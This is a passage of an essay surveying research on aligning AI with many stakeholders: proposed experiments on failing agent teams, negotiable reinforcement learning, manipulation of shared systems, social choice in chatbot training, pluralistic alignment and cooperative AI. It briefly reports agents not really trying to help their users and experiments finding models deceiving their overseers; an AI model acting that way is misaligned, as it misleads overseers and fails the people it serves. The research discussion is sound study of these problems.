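We can't tell from the existing experiments whether teams did worse because their agents interacted or because each agent had a smaller job and knew less. In the sepsis task, the single agent had the whole job, while each coder had about an eighth of it. In *Worse Together*, the coordinators could see every user's request and act for everyone.

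A better experiment might go like this:

1. Before the experiment begins, the users write down what they want and which results they would reject.
2. The researchers test each agent alone in the role it will have in the group, with the same small job and the same partial information. Recorded messages stand in for its colleagues, and some of those colleagues are careless or dishonest. Only agents that consistently act as their users would want go on to the next step.
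3. These agents work together on new tasks.
4. Whenever the group fails, the researchers go back to the decisions that led to the failure and rerun them with one change at a time.

The changes in the last step would separate the explanations.

| Change | If it prevents the failure |
|---|---|
| Tell one agent what is about to happen | The agent meant well but did not see the problem, which is incompetence |
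| Replace one agent with a human expert who works for the same user and has the same information and powers | If the agent already knew what would happen, it was not really trying to help its user, which is misalignment |
| Let all the agents make a binding agreement, after no change to a single agent has helped its own user | The agents were aligned and still failed together |

Only the last result would show that agents can each be aligned in the more demanding sense and still form a misaligned group. Researchers could then follow the method Pierucci and colleagues recommend, varying what the agents can see, how much they remember, and whether they act in turn or all at once. If the failure disappeared when the agents took turns, for example, the rules of the game would be part of the cause.

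By this test, the sepsis result looks more like a fault in single agents than a failure of composition, since giving one coder a new role was often enough for the team to succeed. But the new role also allowed that coder to change other agents' work. A human expert without that permission might have kept quiet too, and nobody has tested this.

The screening in the second step could never cover every situation, so a determined defender could always say it had missed something. The experiment would also be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and each failure would need many reruns. Smaller groups would cost less, but they might not fail in the same way. Most of the Sonnet 5 agents took part in groups of four, while nearly all of them did nothing in groups of sixteen.

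## Designing AI for many stakeholders

Rival companies and countries have no common authority that could appoint a lead agent for all their AI systems. They would need either one AI system they could agree to share or separate systems that could make and keep agreements. Researchers have worked on both, though most were addressing smaller problems than extinction. Of the 29 research directions Critch and Krueger proposed in 2020, only four were about many people and many systems.

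### Sharing a system with someone who sees the facts differently

Suppose two countries are considering building one powerful AI system together instead of racing to build one each. They want different things, so they must agree on how much the system will do for each of them. In the simplest arrangement, the system adds up what the two countries want, using fixed weights such as 60 and 40 percent. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parties agree about the facts, every Pareto-optimal arrangement takes this form. An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off.

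*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that fixed weights are a mistake when the parties have different beliefs. Critch mainly wanted to prevent an arms race between nations by making a shared system more attractive than separate ones. He was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on existential risk from AI and announced the result in *New paper* (2017).

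*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with an example about dividing a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide it. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. So both prefer the second plan, which is a bet on the colour.

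To be Pareto-optimal, the system must choose the action at each step that maximizes

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ is person 1's starting weight, P₁ is the probability, under person 1's beliefs, of everything the system has since observed, and E₁ is how well person 1 would expect to do if the system took the action. The symbols for person 2 work the same way. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red.

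| What the robot does | Alice's part | Bob's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Alice the cake | 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Cuts it in half | 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 1 | 10 |
| Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

The robot gives Alice the cake because she predicted the colour better. If the disagreement were milder, with each of them only 60 percent sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and under the same formula the robot would cut the cake in half.

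The shift can become drastic over time. Suppose two countries share a system that manages a river, and the system starts by giving their interests equal weight. Country A thinks each year has an 80 percent chance of being dry, while country B thinks the chance is 40 percent. After three dry years, A's weight is eight times B's, since 0.8/0.4 is 2 and 2³ is 8. A then has about 89 percent of the total weight.

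Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this on a simulated robot crossing a frozen lake. Person 1 wanted it to reach one goal and believed its steps always succeeded. Person 2 wanted it to reach a different goal and believed one step in five slipped. On a lake where nothing slipped, the robot set off towards person 2's goal but turned towards person 1's after eight clean steps, a run that had only a 17 percent chance under person 2's beliefs. On a slippery lake, the first step went wrong. Person 1 had thought this impossible, so the weight the robot gave to person 1's goal immediately dropped to zero.

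Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing person, Person 2, expected at each moment. Person 2 stayed hopeful until the robot turned, and then expected much less. They point out that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. The formula is useful only if the parties will keep their deal, which is a serious problem between countries, because a government that had lost most of its say in a powerful AI system over a few bad forecasts might well try to seize or sabotage the system.

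The deal may also be worse than it looks, because Alice and Bob both expect 27 but only one of them will get any cake. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity", since people agree on the plan only because they disagree about the facts. The formula is less risky than the example suggests, though. If half a cake were worth 29 to each of them, the bet would still be worth only 27, and the robot would cut the cake in half. Countries that care far more about surviving than about dominating are in this position, so a shared system would mostly avoid gambling with their survival.

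The countries would still have to agree on the starting weights, which leaves them with the same kind of dispute the two delegates had over the seabed. Applying the formula also requires knowing what each country wants and believes.

### People who exaggerate what they want

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens if people can mislead a system they share. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot tries to help one person and learns what she wants by watching her, so she has good reason to show her preferences honestly. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot watches several people and then tries to do what is best for them as a group, so each person has a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

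Suppose Ann wants the house at 20 degrees and Ben wants it at 24, and a household robot learns what temperature to choose by averaging the ones they set. If both are honest, it chooses 22. If Ben sets the heating to 28 while the robot is watching, it chooses 24, which is what he wants. Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that finds such misleading demonstrations very quickly in a small simulated world, so we can't rely on manipulation being too hard to work out.

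A better rule for combining what people show the robot would not solve the problem in general. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule chooses among three or more outcomes and people may have any preferences, then either one person always decides or somebody will sometimes gain by lying. For example, five housemates might vote on the robot's evening job. Two want it to cook, two want it to clean, and the fifth wants it to mend the roof but would rather it cleaned than cooked. If the fifth votes honestly, cooking and cleaning tie, but if she pretends that cleaning is her favourite, cleaning wins.

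There are exceptions for special kinds of preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three people rating a chatbot's answer out of ten. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the others think it deserves a 6. The average is 5, but the first person can bring it down to 4 by giving a 0. If the developer uses the median instead, the result stays at 6 whatever the first person does. The median works here because each rater wants the result to be as close as possible to one favourite number. Most choices that countries would leave to a powerful AI system don't involve preferences of this kind.

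Later in 2020, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues found another way around the theorem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. People may be honest if the robot learns from work whose results they have to live with. A gardener who plants only tomatoes to convince a shared robot that she loves them gets only tomatoes from her own planting. The number β represents how much people care about the results of their own work compared with what the robot does later. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a lie loses a person at least β and gains them at most 10, so nobody lies when β is above 10. Even a low β helps. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that allow manipulation falls from one third to one ninth as β rises from 0 to 1.

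However, β gets smaller as the AI gets more powerful. If a system will run much of the economy for decades, what people do while it is learning hardly matters to them compared with what it will do afterwards. The method therefore suits a robot in a garden much better than a superintelligence owned jointly by several governments.

People can easily manipulate a system that learns from them, as Microsoft found in 2016 with its chatbot Tay. Tay was meant to learn conversation from Twitter users, but pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues note that the pranksters sent extreme messages, and many of them, which amounts to exaggerating and voting many times.

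### The voting rule inside a chatbot

Developers already combine the wishes of many people when they train chatbots, though they rarely describe it that way. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. If people disagree about which answer is better, their conflicting choices still have to be combined into a single score for each answer.

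*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) analyses the usual training method using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. Under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the method ranks answers by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer ranks high if people tend to prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative, even if few people like it best.

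Conitzer and colleagues show how much the rule for combining rankings matters, using an example in which 23 people rank three options. We can think of the options as three answers to a question about assisted dying.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. B wins under a third rule, ranked pairs. All three rules are respectable. A developer who uses the standard method is using the Borda count, perhaps without knowing it.

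The standard method also has more specific faults:

- Near-copies can change the winner. Suppose 60 people prefer answer X and 40 prefer Y. If someone adds a paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below it, X gets 120 points and Y gets 140. Chatbots produce paraphrases all the time.
- A real reward model can't score every answer separately, because it has to judge answers nobody has rated. In some cases, it then prefers an answer that every single person thought was worse.
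- One comparison per person can't show how strongly people feel. If they split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or half of them may be outraged by each.

Researchers have proposed a remedy for each of these except the second. One is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Another is to ask each person for two comparisons instead of one, which reveals much more about how preferences vary.

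Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. In the example above, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The unbeatable mixture gives A 3 times in 11, B 7 times and C once. Halpern and colleagues report that this method has the smallest worst-case loss of welfare, at least approximately, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons of this kind.

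Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a voting rule explicitly and in advance. A jury would rank the answers to each question, the rule would combine the rankings, and the developer would train the chatbot on the result. Developers could choose jurors who resemble the whole population, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies.

They also point out that groups that can't agree on an AI system could each build their own, just as friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up. They think it might be best to avoid having several AI systems with competing goals, since these might fight, or at least to design the systems so that conflict is less likely. Trying to please everyone by letting each group build its own system may therefore create the multipolar scenario that Critch and Clifton worry about.

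### Pluralistic alignment

Since 2024, many researchers have asked how one system could reflect disagreement instead of settling it. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Take the question of whether a city should ban cars from its centre:

- An Overton-pluralistic system sets out all the reasonable views on the ban. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
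- A steerable system answers from whatever point of view the user asks for, such as a shopkeeper's.
- A distributional system gives each answer as often as people in the population would. If 60 percent of residents support the ban, it supports the ban in 60 percent of its answers.

Critics of ordinary training think something like this is necessary. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training on average preferences erases real differences between people, though it may look democratic. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of steering, since the system adopts one user's values. Halpern and colleagues caution that a personalized system may keep confirming what its user already thinks.

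The methods have become simpler. In 2024, one team combined a general model with several smaller ones, each trained to represent a community, and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to produce several perspectives. The method in *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires no extra training. It identifies the values relevant to a question and adjusts the model's internal activity to favour each in turn. The paper applies this method to all three kinds of pluralism.

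Distributional pluralism has had less attention. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) says that many papers measure how far a model's answers differ from a population's, but few try to close the gap. It also casts doubt on the 2024 method, because it is hard to check whether a model trained to represent a community does so.

This work is mostly about what a chatbot says. That is useful for questions of opinion, but a shared system with real power would also have to act. A list of reasonable views does not settle whether to fire a missile. A distributional system would be worse, because if 10 percent of people wanted to fire it, the system would do so one time in ten. The same objection applies to the mixtures in Nash learning. Countries that shared a powerful system would probably want it to take irreversible steps only with very broad agreement, and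 none of the three kinds of pluralism provides for that.

### When the AI systems are separate too

The best-known research agenda for settings with many people and many AI systems is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind. It examines how AI could help people, machines and institutions find ways to improve everyone's situation, and sorts the work into four abilities. For example, two shipping companies might use AI agents to share a canal lock.

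| Ability | What the agents at the lock would need |
|---|---|
| Understanding | To predict what the other agent wants, believes and will do |
| Communication | To exchange schedules in a form both can interpret and trust |
| Commitment | To make promises that the other can rely on |
| Institutions | Shared rules, such as a queue, a record of who has cheated, or a referee |

Research on commitment includes programs that read each other's code before they act. Dafoe and colleagues warned that the abilities that help agents cooperate can also do harm. An agent that understands others well can deceive them, one that can commit itself can make threats, and a group that cooperates well can work together against everyone else. Making AI systems better at cooperating in general is therefore not enough, and researchers also have to ask who will be cooperating with whom.

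Google DeepMind has since published two papers closer to how companies now use AI. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. One agent might search for data, another analyse it and a third write the report. If so, developers who tested each agent separately would miss when the group became dangerous. The paper proposes that agents deal with each other in controlled markets, fully or partly sealed off from the rest of the economy, with auditable records, reputations that agents can lose, and human oversight. These are some of the institutions from the 2020 agenda, applied to machines. They would also need an owner or a regulator, and rival states do not share one.

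*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, examines how agents delegate tasks. When one agent hands work to another, which hands part of it to a third, it can become unclear who was supposed to check the result. The paper argues that delegation must transfer authority and responsibility along with the work, and it recommends splitting tasks until someone can verify the parts. This would have helped the coders on the sepsis program only if one of the parts had been making sure that patients survived.

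*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies an idea from economics to AI agents. In a principal-agent problem, someone delegates a job to an agent that knows more about it and may want something else. The agent might hide what it knows or does. The paper argues that AI agents fit this description because each works from its own limited context, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and experiments have found some models deceiving their overseers.

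Their example is a gold mine whose owner earns $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if he doesn't. Hard work raises the chance of a find from one third to two thirds, but the owner can't see whether the miner is working hard. If the miner's wage is fixed at zero, he doesn't work hard, and the owner expects $1,000. If the owner promises him $100 for a find, working hard is worth it to the miner as long as he values the extra effort at less than about $33. The owner then expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

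A language model has no obvious use for $100, so for AI the bonus would have to be something that training makes it seek. Better monitoring and tests that reveal an agent's real aims are easier to apply to AI. The comparison also fits only agents that have aims of their own. A bonus would not have helped the agents that ordered dinner before reading their messages, because they were careless or badly equipped.

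People can also ask whether to delegate at all. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) weighs an AI system's alignment against the accuracy of its beliefs and its capabilities. Suppose you have to bet on a coin that has already landed. You win 1 if right and lose 1 if wrong, so on your own you can expect 0. An AI system that can see the coin would win 1 every time. Even if it kept 0.3 for itself, you would be better off letting it bet. People use financial advisers who charge fees for the same reason.

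But Herrmann and colleagues prove that letting a system make every decision you might face is rational only if you would agree with all its preferences once you knew what it believed and valued. This requires nearly perfect alignment. They add that a more capable system gets into situations its user would never have faced, such as high-stakes negotiations with other machines.

This result helps with the dispute about Critch's boards. A fairly well-aligned system may be good enough for a board that delegates only one kind of decision to its AI chief executive, such as choosing suppliers, but a board that cancels all its check-ins is close to delegating everything. The result supports Christiano's view that a small misalignment is serious when nobody can correct it. However, it assumes a single decision-maker, so it doesn't address Critch's worry that each board might be right to delegate,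 given what its rivals are doing, and yet they might all still wish that nobody had.

### Whether the work is worth doing now

In 2021 Christiano favored research on existing institutions over work on multi-agent learning or computational social choice, because he expected aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as people. Among ways of making humanity more capable, he thought improving cooperation was more worthwhile than giving people bigger brains, but less worthwhile than helping people and institutions hold more accurate beliefs.

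Shulman's doubts were about timing, because he thought that AI systems that are aligned with their users and capable enough can do the technical work on multi-agent learning themselves. Kosoy was a partial exception among the critics, since she agreed that aligning one system with several users needs extra research on how to balance the users' goals and keep users from gaming the system.

Critch's example of useful technical work was the blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. People can use it to write smart contracts, programs that carry out a deal automatically and that both sides can read beforehand. He said that this came from a technical insight and that more such insights were worth looking for, though he didn't claim that it would save the world.

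The example partly supports him. Smart contracts let strangers make binding deals without a court, but only about things that software controls, such as digital money. An agreement to pause work in two countries' data centres would still need inspectors.

Shulman's argument has become stronger since 2021. Halpern and colleagues disclose that AI models contributed to the conceptual development and writing of their survey, so AI is already doing some of this research. Much of the work described here consists of theorems, which are easier to postpone than a treaty. But waiting is a problem if the results have to influence what people build. Critch and Russell wanted joint ownership to look attractive before countries committed to separate systems. If an aligned superintelligence explained the formula after countries had raced to build their own systems, it would be too late to influence that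 choice.

Christiano's argument seems to me the hardest to answer, because the results so far are mostly about what a shared system should do once people have agreed to share it, with little about how to get a suspicious government to agree. When the AI companies and governments looked for a way to slow down in 2026, they discussed audits, embedded evaluators, hotlines and antitrust law, all of which belong to existing institutions. But some technical work serves those institutions directly. An evaluator needs ways to test groups of agents, and a treaty that relied on a jointly built AI, like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, would need some rule for weighing what each country wants.

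### Critch's forecast five years later

Critch suspected in 2021 that researchers concerned with existential risk would keep neglecting many-to-many delegation for at least three to five years, a period that has now ended. One of his reasons was that people like Christiano doubted the value of the work.

Work in this area received funding early. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from donors worried about large-scale risks, and later published the report by Hammond and colleagues on risks from many agents. Conitzer runs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University on the foundations of cooperative AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk was already working on conflict between AI systems when Critch made his forecast.

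The research literature took longer to develop. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues wrote that little work connected computational social choice with the alignment of modern AI. By 2026, there was enough for Halpern and colleagues to survey, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods, data sets and position papers from every year since 2023, including one on health care. In the literature on groups of AI systems, *Gradual Disempowerment*, the two DeepMind papers and most of the experiments with teams of agents appeared in 2025 or 2026.

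Critch was roughly right about the first three years, but by the fifth the subject was no longer obscure. Commercial demand explains part of the change. Companies now sell teams of agents and want them to work, and Critch had predicted that industry would take up the problems that earn money. Much of the social choice research has a different aim, to treat people with different values fairly.

The work he most wanted is still scarce. Nearly all the new methods assume either that a developer can choose the voting rule or that a company controls all the agents. Few papers start, as Desai and colleagues did, with two nations that must decide whether to share a powerful system, and fewer still address what would stop the losing nation from withdrawing.
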